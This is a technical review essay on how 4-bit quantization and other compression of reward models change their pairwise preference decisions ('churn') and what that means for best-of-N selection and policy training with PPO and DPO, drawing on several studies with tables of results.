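A compressed reward model can be right as often as the original and still disagree with it on many pairs. Decision churn is the share of pairwise preferences that differ between the two versions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in compressed language models, which could keep their test accuracy while similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips.

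Shewale and colleagues counted flips in reward models. They compressed eight of them from 16 to 4 bits per weight, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from a family called GRM, and had both versions score the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench. They used four quantization methods:

- INT4-RTN rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels.
- NF4 spaces the levels to suit weights that follow a normal distribution.
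- FP4 uses a 4-bit floating-point format.
- GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output on sample texts stays close to the original output.

They did not run GPTQ on the GRM models, which leaves 30 combinations of model and method.

### How accuracy hides changed decisions

A flip is harmful if the original model was right and the compressed one is wrong, and helpful in the opposite case. With $n$ pairs,

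$$\text{churn} = \frac{\text{harmful} + \text{helpful}}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{harmful}}{n}$$

so flips in opposite directions add up in the churn but cancel in the accuracy. The clearest case is the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on Llama 3.2, under NF4. Quantization made 60 decisions worse and 59 better. Accuracy fell by one pair in 2,985, or 0.03 points, while churn was 119 pairs, or 3.99%.

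The near-perfect balance is partly luck. Before quantization, this model was right on 2,639 pairs and wrong on 346. Quantization reversed about 2% of the right decisions and 17% of the wrong ones. Because there were so many more right decisions to begin with, the number of reversals in each direction came out almost equal.

Other combinations were less balanced, such as the 0.6-billion-parameter model under INT4-RTN, which had 258 harmful flips and 110 helpful ones and lost 5 points of accuracy. In 15 of the 24 Skywork combinations, the fall in accuracy was statistically significant even after Shewale and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so their description of the usual accuracy check as "close to blind" is too strong as a general claim. In those cases accuracy shows that something changed but understates how much. The 5-point fall, for example, came with a churn of 12.3%.

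The table gives the churn of the Skywork models in per cent, with the change in accuracy under NF4 for comparison:

| Parameters | NF4 | FP4 | INT4-RTN | GPTQ | Accuracy change under NF4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.8 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 7.7 | −2.08 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 | −0.97 |
| 3 billion | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.90 |
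| 4 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.44 |
| 8 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.20 |

Churn falls steadily as models get larger under every method except GPTQ, which did unusually badly on the 1-billion-parameter model. GPTQ reproduced that model's layer outputs with about a third of INT4-RTN's error but changed more decisions, so small errors in layer outputs evidently don't guarantee small errors in the margins.

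Quantization therefore damages small models the most. This is a problem for extreme compression, because the highest compression ratios come from removing parameters first and then quantizing the rest. A 400-million-parameter model at 4 bits is smaller than any model in the table, and its churn would probably be at least as high as the 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

The flips are also more common in the harder parts of RewardBench. Churn reached 12 to 13% on adversarial pairs from the LLMBar test, and up to 8.5% on code for the 1-billion-parameter model, but stayed in the low single digits on easy chat.

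### A formula for the chance of a flip

Suppose the original model gives a pair the margin $m$ and the compressed model gives it $m + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an error caused by rounding. Shewale and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that it doesn't depend on $m$. If $m$ is positive, the decision flips when $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$, which has probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $m$ is negative, the decision flips when $\varepsilon$ is above $|m|$, and by symmetry the probability is the same. So in both cases

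$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the compressed margin minus the original margin, measured over a set of pairs scored with both versions. For the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model under NF4, $\sigma$ was 0.75. A margin of 1.5 is then two standard deviations from zero, and the decision flips about 2% of the time. At a margin of 0.375, half a standard deviation from zero, it flips about 31% of the time, and at a margin of 0 the chance is 50%.

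On the Bradley–Terry scale, a margin of 0.375 means that about 59% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so many flips occur on pairs that people disagree about anyway.

The formula also gives the churn of a whole dataset. If $\rho$ is the density of $|m|$ near zero, meaning the share of pairs per unit of margin, and this density is roughly constant over the range where flips happen, then

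$$\text{churn} \approx \rho \int_0^\infty \Phi\!\left(-\frac{t}{\sigma}\right) dt = \frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Churn is proportional to the rounding noise and to the number of close pairs. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives an equivalent relation for a language model's choice of its most probable next token. The relation matched the measured rate of changed choices to within about 10% on each of five collections of text.

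The relation helps explain why larger reward models are more stable. Under NF4, $\sigma$ fell by only 30%, from 1.31 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter one, but the share of comparisons with a margin below $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Larger models benefit mostly from wider margins, which leave fewer decisions close enough for the noise to reverse.

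### Where the formula fails

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For the 1-billion-parameter model under NF4, Shewale and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted a churn of 7.3% on the other half, but the actual churn was 3.8%. They could not explain the gap. One possible cause is that compression shrinks some margins towards zero, which increases $\sigma$ but cannot reverse a decision. However, when they added shrinkage and a constant shift to the formula, its predictions on new pairs improved in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

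For generative judges, the formula sometimes underestimates churn instead. A generative judge is an ordinary language model that reads two answers and names the better one, so its margin is the difference between the scores it gives to the verdicts "A" and "B". For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under INT4-RTN, the formula predicted 23.6% churn, but the actual churn was 37.6%. Many of this judge's decisions flipped at margins of three to five standard deviations, where normally distributed noise would cause almost no flips.

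The formula also does not help find the pairs that will flip. For a given model and method, $\sigma$ is constant, so ranking pairs by $|m|/\sigma$ gives the same order as ranking them by $|m|$. The raw margin already predicts flips very well. Given a random RewardBench pair that flipped and a random one that did not, the flipped pair has the smaller margin about 93% of the time.

A developer can estimate overall churn more accurately by measuring it on a sample from the same dataset than by using the formula. Shewale and colleagues measured churn on 200 RewardBench pairs and used the result as the prediction for the remaining pairs. This prediction was off by 1.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better when the sample came from a different dataset. With $\sigma$ estimated on RewardBench, it predicted churn on a set of mathematics problems with an average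 error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 when the RewardBench churn was used as the prediction. A simple logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula on the mathematics problems, so the benefit comes from using the margins and not from assuming normal noise.

Churn also doesn't measure how much compression shrinks the margins. On the same mathematics problems, INT4-RTN reduced the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margins by about 41% on average, and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 3%. The smaller model's shrinkage is harmless in best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by 1.7. Multiplying the scores by 1.7 would correct it on average.

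### What changes in best-of-N selection

Shewale and colleagues then measured how churn affects the answers a system returns. They took 1,000 mathematics problems, half from MATH-500 and half from the easier GSM8K, with 64 sampled solutions to each, and let the original and the compressed reward model each pick the best. The 16-bit scores had only 32 to 39 distinct values per problem, so two or more solutions often tied for first place. In the table, the figures for different solutions leave out changes that involved such a tie, while those for different final answers include them:

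| Reward model and method | RewardBench accuracy change (points) | RewardBench churn (%) | Different solution picked (%) | Different final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion, NF4 | −0.60 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| GRM, 2 billion, INT4-RTN | −0.84 | 5.0 | 22.1 | 4.2 |
| Skywork, 1 billion, NF4 | −0.03 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 4.5 |
| Skywork, 1 billion, GPTQ | −4.22 | 9.2 | 42.7 | 6.6 |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion, NF4 | −2.08 | 6.8 | 47.7 | 7.1 |
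| Skywork, 0.6 billion, INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 12.3 | 65.7 | 9.6 |

The pick changes much more often than a RewardBench decision does, probably because the best few of 64 solutions have similar scores, so the choice between them depends on small margins that quantization disturbs. Adding candidates adds close competitors. For the 1-billion-parameter model under NF4, the share of changed picks, this time including ties, rose from 33% with 8 candidates to 50% with 64.

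Most of these changes did not matter on mathematics problems, because the two solutions reached the same final answer. The effect on accuracy was small, and could be clearly distinguished from zero in only four of 24 comparisons (six combinations at four values of N). In those four, accuracy was 0.3 to 1.0 points higher with the original model.

These results are less informative about open-ended requests, such as those in AlpacaEval. Two different letters of advice aren't interchangeable for scoring the way two solutions that both end in "42" are. For these requests, the share of changed picks is probably the more relevant number, and it is unknown whether the new picks are worse.

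Across the six combinations, the share of changed picks had a slightly higher rank correlation with benchmark churn (0.89) than with the loss of benchmark accuracy (0.77). Six cases are very few, and the difference comes entirely from the 1-billion-parameter model under NF4. Still, this model shows how accuracy can mislead, because it lost only 0.03 points but changed 34.5% of its picks, while the GRM model under INT4-RTN lost 28 times as much and changed 22.1%.

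The same pool of problems allows a comparison between using a smaller reward model and quantizing its weights. In best-of-32 selection, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 81.8% accuracy, the 0.6-billion-parameter one reached 81.0%, and the smaller model quantized with INT4-RTN reached 80.0%. Having 92% fewer parameters lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, and crude 4-bit rounding lowered it by another 1.0. On this task, the much smaller model was nearly as useful as the large one, and the choice of quantizer mattered at least as much as the loss of parameters.

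Systems can recover most of the loss by using both models. Shewale and colleagues scored all 32 solutions with the compressed 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used the 8-billion-parameter model to rescore the top solution and any others with scores close to it. This required the large model for about a quarter of the comparisons. It closed 84% of the accuracy gap and used an estimated 52% less compute for scoring than running the large model on every solution. A simpler rule, which rescores a fixed number of top solutions with the large model, did slightly better with the same amount of compute.

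### Persuasive wrong answers

Sampled solutions contain ordinary mistakes, whereas a policy in training can exploit the reward model's specific weaknesses. For a harder test, Shewale and colleagues assembled 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a 7-billion-parameter language model had written to be persuasive. In this test, a harmful flip is a case where the original reward model ranked the correct solution first and the compressed model did not.

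Under INT4-RTN, the four Skywork models with up to 3 billion parameters had 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked a wrong solution first on 10.5% of problems, up from 5.9% before quantization. The 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, with 10 harmful flips and 7 helpful ones.

The effect differs between the models in the pooled figure. The two built on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, had 106 harmful flips and 25 helpful ones. The two built on Llama 3.2 had 40 harmful flips and 29 helpful ones, and neither showed a clear effect by itself. The damage therefore depends on the starting model as well as on size.

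NF4's effect differed between model families. On the same four Skywork models, it caused 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones, but on the two GRM models it caused 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones, making those models harder to mislead. Rounding noise can remove flaws as well as add them, so a developer can't assume that a method that was safe or even beneficial for one reward model will be safe for another.

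Shewale and colleagues expected quantization to do more damage when wrong answers were more persuasive, so they had a 32-billion-parameter model write new wrong answers and kept the most persuasive. Instead, the effect disappeared, because the new answers often beat the correct solution even in the original model, leaving few correct decisions for quantization to reverse. This suggests that compression matters most for answers of intermediate persuasiveness. The result also limits what the experiment can show about reinforcement learning, where a policy adapts to one particular reward model for thousands of steps. The researchers did not train a policy, and all their best-of-N tests used mathematics problems, so the effect of these changed decisions on a trained chat model remains unmeasured.

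### Precision below 4 bits

No published study appears to have tested a reward model below 4 bits. The closest experiments, on language models and a classifier, suggest that a model's behaviour deteriorates quickly below that precision.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured a preference in a language model as they reduced its precision. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained two more copies on those lists. These two copies picked up the preference, although the lists never mentioned pandas. Masud and Shefa quantized them with HQQ, a method that needs no sample data, and measured how likely they were to name the panda as their favourite animal. They trained control models on lists from an ordinary copy.

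| Bits per weight | Controls (%) | Models with the preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.3 | 53.1 and 55.8 |
| 8 | 17.1 | 56.5 and 56.9 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 65.2 and 71.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 12.7 and 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

Compression to 8 bits changed little. At 3 bits even the original model, which had no special training, answered differently, and at 2 bits the models no longer produced words. At 4 bits the result depended on the method. HQQ strengthened the preference, but NF4 cut it to between 28% and 30%, even though their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. When Masud and Shefa kept the sizes of HQQ's errors but shuffled which weights they fell on, the gap between these models and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. The total amount of rounding error is therefore a poor predictor of how compression changes a preference.

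These models answer in words rather than scores, so they are not reward models, and they learned the preference in an unusual, indirect way. Other copies, trained on text that openly mentioned pandas, kept their preference at 50% to 53% under both 4-bit methods when the output layer stayed at 16 bits. A reward model learns from explicit labels, so it may behave more like the second group.

Some compression methods can avoid the collapse at 2 bits. Felicio found that plain rounding to 2 bits changed 94 to 100% of a language model's next-token choices. But *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a 2-bit method that encodes several weights together, then briefly trains the model against a 4-bit version to repair it. The compressed models averaged 63 to 68% accuracy in question answering. Results for generated text varied much more, with models keeping 51 to 100% of their original performance. A 2-bit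 reward model may therefore be feasible, but nobody seems to have shown how many of the original model's preference decisions it would keep.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. Laya doesn't judge human preferences, but like Pan's TinyRM it builds on ModernBERT, and it is about the size of the larger TinyRM models. Rounding one group of its attention weights to 4 bits changed 6.8% of its decisions, and rounding them to 3 bits changed 18%. The number of weights sharing a scaling factor mattered just as much. With the whole encoder at 4 bits, 5.5% of decisions changed when every 32 weights shared a factor, but 76% changed when a whole weight matrix shared one.

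### Churn when compression removes parameters

Extreme compression replaces the reward model with a smaller one, and for that case nobody seems to have published churn directly. The accuracies of the two models do set limits on it. If the original is right on a share $a$ of pairs and the replacement on a share $b$, then

$$|a-b| \;\le\; \text{churn} \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b)$$

The 8-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork models have RewardBench accuracies of 95.1% and 87.5%, so they must disagree on between 7.5% and 17.4% of the pairs. Disagreement is lowest if the larger model is right on every pair that the smaller one gets right, and highest if the two are never wrong on the same pair. Reducing the parameters 13-fold therefore changes at least six times as many decisions as quantizing the large model with NF4, which changes 1.2%.

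Khan and Tiwari compared both kinds of compression on one model, Laya. Deleting the top 12 of its 28 layers made it about 1.5 times smaller and changed 44% of its decisions on data similar to its training data. A short round of distillation, in which the shortened model learned to reproduce the original's probabilities, reduced this to 9%. On questions from public benchmarks, a kind of data the model had not trained on, distillation only reduced the figure from 62% to 45%.

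The original model performed close to chance on those benchmark questions, so its margins were probably small and easy to reverse. Even so, the gap is a concern for distilled reward models, because a student that agrees with its teacher on familiar data can still disagree with it often on new kinds of text, and a policy keeps producing new text during training.

Deleting layers can also distort the scores before it changes decisions. When Khan and Tiwari removed only the top six layers, fewer than 1% of decisions changed on familiar data, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 6% to 39%. Dividing the model's raw scores by one suitable constant reduced the gap to about 4%. The equivalent for a reward model would be to rescale its margins before PPO.

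### Measuring churn in practice

A developer can check a compressed reward model with 200 to 500 problems. Shewale and colleagues found that samples of this size predict churn, the share of preference decisions that compression changes, to within about one percentage point on further pairs from the same source. Pairs generated by the policy are better than published pairs, though less convenient, because churn depends heavily on the data. For example, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on familiar data and 21.4% on the public benchmarks.

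Before comparing the two versions, the developer should score the sample twice with the original. Any disagreement between these runs is noise unrelated to compression. A reward model that outputs a score may well have no such noise. Khan and Tiwari reran the uncompressed Laya with different batch sizes and orderings, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Generative judges are less consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a 2026 study of language models as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and its verdicts differed between runs 6.4% of the time on average. If 6% of such a judge's decisions changed after compression, that would be little evidence that compression was the cause.

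The next step, which needs no human labels, is to score every pair with both the original and compressed models and count the flips, or pairs whose margin changes sign. Keeping the final scores in 32-bit precision avoids the ties that 16-bit scores produce, which look like changed decisions. If 20 of 500 pairs flip, the churn (the share of pairs that flip) is 4%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. A sample of 200 pairs is enough to detect churn in a small model, but it would contain only two or three flips for an 8-billion-parameter model under NF4.

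Any report should include both churn and accuracy, because neither can replace the other. In Felicio's example, two methods of deleting weights changed nearly the same share of token choices in the language model Gemma-3-4B, but one compressed version lost 33 points of accuracy on mathematics problems and the other gained 5. If the pairs have labels, the counts of harmful and helpful flips show both quantities. Plotting the compressed margins against the original ones is also useful, because the slope shows whether the scores have shrunk and $\beta$ needs adjusting.

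Finally, someone should read the pairs whose preferred answer changed, starting with those where the original margin was smallest. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model under NF4, the quarter of comparisons with the smallest margins contained 98% of the flips. If people find both answers in these pairs about equally good, the flips are probably harmless. Flips at wide margins are rare but should be checked separately, because random rounding noise would almost never cause them. They may point to a kind of answer that the compressed model consistently misjudges.

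## Training a policy on a smaller or weaker reward model

Accuracy and churn describe the reward model, but a developer wants a good policy and can only measure that by training one. In a fair test, the developer would train one policy with a large reward model and one with each of several compressed versions of it, for example 4, 16, 64 and 256 times smaller. Every run would use the same starting policy, prompts and optimizer. The developer would repeat each run several times with different random seeds, because chance affects which answers the policy samples and therefore what it learns.

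The runs should also have the same KL budget, which limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. Using the same coefficient $\beta$ for every reward model does not ensure this, because compression can change the scale of the scores. The developer therefore has to train with several values of $\beta$ for each reward model and compare policies that end at about the same KL divergence.

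Another control separates the effect of compression from that of size. For every compressed model, the developer trains a reward model of the same size directly on the original preference data. In the earlier example, the policy reached a win rate of 40% with the original reward model and 38% with the compressed one. If a policy trained with the small model built from scratch reached 35%, the smaller size would account for a loss of 5 points, and compression would recover 3 of them. If it also reached 38%, the developer could have skipped the large model. A very simple reward, such as one for longer answers, is also a useful control.

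This experiment needs a lot of compute. Testing nine reward models (the original, four compressed and four trained from scratch) with three values of $\beta$ and three seeds takes 81 training runs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one PPO run with a policy and a reward model of 13 billion parameters each took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips. At that rate, 81 consecutive runs would take eight months. In the same paper, generating answers in larger batches made a run five times faster but lowered the policy's average score by 0.6 points.

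Generating the policy's answers took more than 95% of that time, so even a reward model that needed no computation would have shortened the run by less than 5%. In this kind of training, a small reward model mainly saves memory.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so the evidence must come from studies that train policies with separately built reward models of different sizes, or with reward models of similar size but different quality.

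### Reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues used Tülu 2, a family of open language models built on Llama 2. The policy was always the 13-billion-parameter version. They trained reward models from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, each on two sets of data. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs of answers rated by GPT-4, and the "mix" adds five other datasets for a total of about 260,000 pairs.

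They tested the four reward models directly, on RewardBench and by best-of-16 selection, and then used each one to train the policy with PPO. In the table, best-of-16 is an average over tests that require longer answers, GSM is the GSM8K mathematics test, and the overall average covers 11 tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
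|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The other three reward models beat the small UltraFeedback model on both direct tests, by 12 to 19 points on RewardBench. Only the large UltraFeedback model produced a better policy overall, by 0.6 points. The two mix models produced slightly worse policies.

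Before PPO, the policy had an overall average of 56.8, a GSM score of 46.0 and an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 5.0%. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the small reward model therefore produced 90% of the large one's overall gain (5.4 of 6.0 points) and 97% of its gain on AlpacaEval, but only 58% of its gain on GSM. These percentages are calculated like retained gain, but they measure the effect of size, because the small model was trained from scratch. It is also only 5.4 times smaller than the large one.

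The 0.6-point improvement may be partly chance. When Ivison and colleagues tested batch sizes, they reported an average of 61.7 for the same small reward model and settings that gave 62.2 in the main comparison. If these were two separate runs, repeating the run changed the average by 0.5 points, about as much as making the reward model five times larger.

The GSM result is also less certain than it looks. Every GSM score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, as would be expected if the test used 200 questions. If so, the difference between 53% and 58% is about one standard error. However, the best-of-16 results differ in the same direction, with GSM scores of 60.5 for both small reward models and 67.0 and 67.5 for the large ones.

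A second experiment also found that a larger reward model helped with reasoning. Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy built on Llama 3, once with a reward model of 8 billion parameters and once with one of 70 billion. The policy's reasoning score fell from 58.6 to 57.0 with the small reward model but rose to 60.8 with the large one. Instruction following, a category that includes AlpacaEval, improved about as much with either, from 42.6 to 56.0 with the small reward model and to 55.8 with the large one.

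The policy trained with the large mix reward model had the highest AlpacaEval score, 31.6%, but this result is hard to interpret. In best-of-16 selection, the same reward model had the lowest AlpacaEval score of the four, 19.0%. Ivison and colleagues also used a weaker KL penalty with the large reward models ($\beta$ = 0.0325) than with the small ones ($\beta$ = 0.05), and they found that lowering $\beta$ raises AlpacaEval scores but reduces GSM scores. The lower $\beta$ cannot fully explain the result, since the policy trained with the large UltraFeedback model had the same $\beta$ and scored only 26.7%.

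Training length matters in a similar way. Ivison and colleagues continued one run for three passes over the prompts, and its AlpacaEval 2 score improved throughout. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a minimum length, peaked halfway through the first pass, and its GSM score peaked at the end of that pass. A compressed reward model could therefore appear to match the original on AlpacaEval only because its policy had trained longer or moved further from its starting point.

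The small reward model was also harder to use. As $\beta$ decreased, the overall performance of its policies dropped sharply, while that of the large model's policies held up and even improved. The small model was more sensitive to the choice of prompts too. When Ivison and colleagues trained policies on mathematics prompts from GSM's training set, both large reward models raised GSM scores substantially, in the best case from 46% to 62%. The small UltraFeedback model gave worse GSM results with these prompts than with UltraFeedback's own. The shortened version of Laya had a similar weakness on unfamiliar data.

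### Preference labels from a model with 125 million parameters

A much smaller reward model can be good enough when it only has to label pairs for DPO. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, to label training data for policies with up to 13 billion parameters, 104 times as many.

They split Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference data, about 100,000 pairs, into two parts. They trained OPT-125M with DPO on the human labels of one part, then used its implicit reward to choose the better answer in each pair of the other part. They then trained a larger policy on these choices, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the same pairs with the human labels.

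A separate reward model built on Mistral-7B served as the gold reward. Policies with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 after training on the small model's labels and 4.63 after training on human labels, up from about 2.2 without any training. With Mistral-7B as the policy, the scores were 7.90 and 7.19, respectively. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred those from the policy trained on the small model's labels about half the time.

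The result for the small policy is best read as a tie. Over five random splits of the data, the average scores were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23. Even if Tao and Li meant standard deviations rather than variances, the standard error would be 0.08, and the difference would still not be clearly above zero.

Tao and Li also came closest to testing a range of sizes. They used trained models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a prompted GPT-4, to label data for the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The three trained models produced nearly equal policies, although the largest was 64 times the size of the smallest. GPT-4's labels were sometimes worse than the smallest model's, probably because GPT-4 had no training on this dataset's labels. These three trained models correspond to the series trained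 from scratch in the ideal experiment. The results suggest that the labelling model's size hardly matters for this task, but a 1.3-billion-parameter policy may be too weak to benefit from better labels.

The result is surprising because OPT-125M's labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out how this could be enough, Tao and Li reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random. The new labels agreed with the originals as often as the small model's did, but the policy trained on them scored only 3.91.

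The small model's mistakes were less harmful because they mostly involved answers of similar quality. When it agreed with the human label, the chosen answer's gold reward was on average 2.27 higher than the rejected one's. When it disagreed, its choice scored on average only 0.36 lower than the human's choice, and in 44.3% of these cases its choice had the higher gold reward. Training on the disagreements alone still raised the policy's score by 1.79, while training on randomly selected pairs with reversed labels lowered it by 0.69. This is evidence that reversing labels between answers of similar quality does little harm to the policy.

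However, Tao and Li measured these gains from a model with no fine-tuning, so the gains include whatever the policy learned by imitating reasonable answers. Even training on labels with random errors produced 70% of the gain from human labels (1.69 of 2.41 points). The differences between labellers would look larger if the gains were measured from a policy that had already learned to imitate such answers.

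### Weighting labels by confidence

If a small reward model errs mostly on close pairs, training should rely less on those pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight. If $m$ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, the weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

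A margin of 0 gives a weight of 0, a margin of 1 gives 0.46, and a margin of 2 gives 0.76. The weight approaches 1 as the margin grows, so no single pair can dominate.

They used OPT-125M and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as labellers. They gave each model a scoring layer instead of using the implicit reward from DPO, and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 30% of the human labels. These labellers agreed with the remaining human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs, depending on the model and the subset of Anthropic's data. Labellers trained by Tao and Li's method agreed on 52% to 57% and took twice as long to train.

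Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above that of the policy's version before preference training. The table gives this win rate in per cent on Anthropic's data:

| Policy | Labeller | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 125 million | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 125 million | 56.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 |
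| OPT, 13 billion | 125 million | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 71.1 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.5 billion | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |

Confidence-weighted labels gave better results than human labels for five of the six policies. In another comparison, policies trained on human labels could also use the 30% of the data used to train the labeller. The weighted labels still gave better results on average over four datasets, with 68.8% against 66.4% for a small OPT policy and 70.6% against 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

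Small labellers may not really be better than people. Each result comes from a single run. Tao and Li's method agreed with the human labels on only about 52% of pairs from the whole dataset, close to chance, yet its policies did about as well as those trained on human labels. This could happen if the win rate responds only weakly to label quality. The baselines may also hide the effect of bad labels. Before preference training, each policy had learned to imitate the answers its own labeller chose, so if it was compared with its own earlier version, a bad labeller would have produced a weaker opponent.

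The comparison with human labels also changes both the source of the labels and the weighting, since only the machine labels have weights. Afzali and colleagues did not report weighting the human labels by the small model's margins, which might have helped just as much. Better evidence for the weighting itself comes from a test that replaced the weight with $\sigma(m)$, which only ranges from 0.5 to 1 and so still gives uncertain pairs considerable influence. The average win rate of the Qwen policies fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

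Margins that shrink under compression are harmless in ordinary DPO, but they change the training when pairs are weighted this way. If quantization halves a margin of 2, the pair's weight drops from 0.76 to 0.46. Before using these weights, a developer should therefore correct the scale of the compressed scores.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Ivison and colleagues found that large differences between reward models had little effect on the policy, but other studies found a strong effect. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with four existing reward models. All four had about 7 billion parameters, so the comparison concerns quality and not size. The researchers measured accuracy on a cleaned version of Anthropic's preference data. They then had people compare each policy's answers with the answers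 marked as chosen in the data:

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Score from Starling-34B | People prefer the policy (%) | Tie (%) | People prefer the chosen answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3 | −8.5 | 51 | 24 | 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2 | −8.2 | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0 | −7.7 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2 | −7.5 | 80 | 18 | 2 |

The order is the same in every column except for a tie at the top, and GPT-4's judgements followed it too. But the policies did not improve in proportion to accuracy. From Ziya to Pythia, accuracy rose by less than 2 points and the share of wins by 22. From Pythia to Starling-7B, accuracy rose by 6 points and the share of wins stayed the same, although losses became rarer. On the helpfulness questions alone, Pythia's accuracy was 8 points lower than Starling-7B's, but its policy scored higher (−7.2 against −7.5).

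The automatic scores may also be biased towards Starling-7B, because they come from Starling-34B, a larger related model that could have similar preferences. The human comparisons avoid this problem and show the top two policies nearly level.

Liu, Yi and colleagues also compared reward models with 1.4 and 34 billion parameters. They used PRO, which trains the policy on answers ranked by a reward model, without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the larger reward model on all their test sets. However, the smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, was right on only 59.4% of pairs, compared with 80.2% for the larger one, and the two came from different developers and model families. The result therefore shows that an inaccurate small reward model is harmful, but leaves open whether an accurate one would be.

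Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, controlled the training of their reward models more closely. They built ten from Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, using five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO under the same settings. They measured each trained policy's win rate against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2 prompts and, for harmlessness, on the safety test XSTest.

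Unlike pairwise accuracy, MRMBench measures a reward model's quality by training a simple classifier on the frozen model's last hidden state, from which the model computes its score. The classifier predicts how people rated an answer on six separate tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On every task, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's corresponding win rate.

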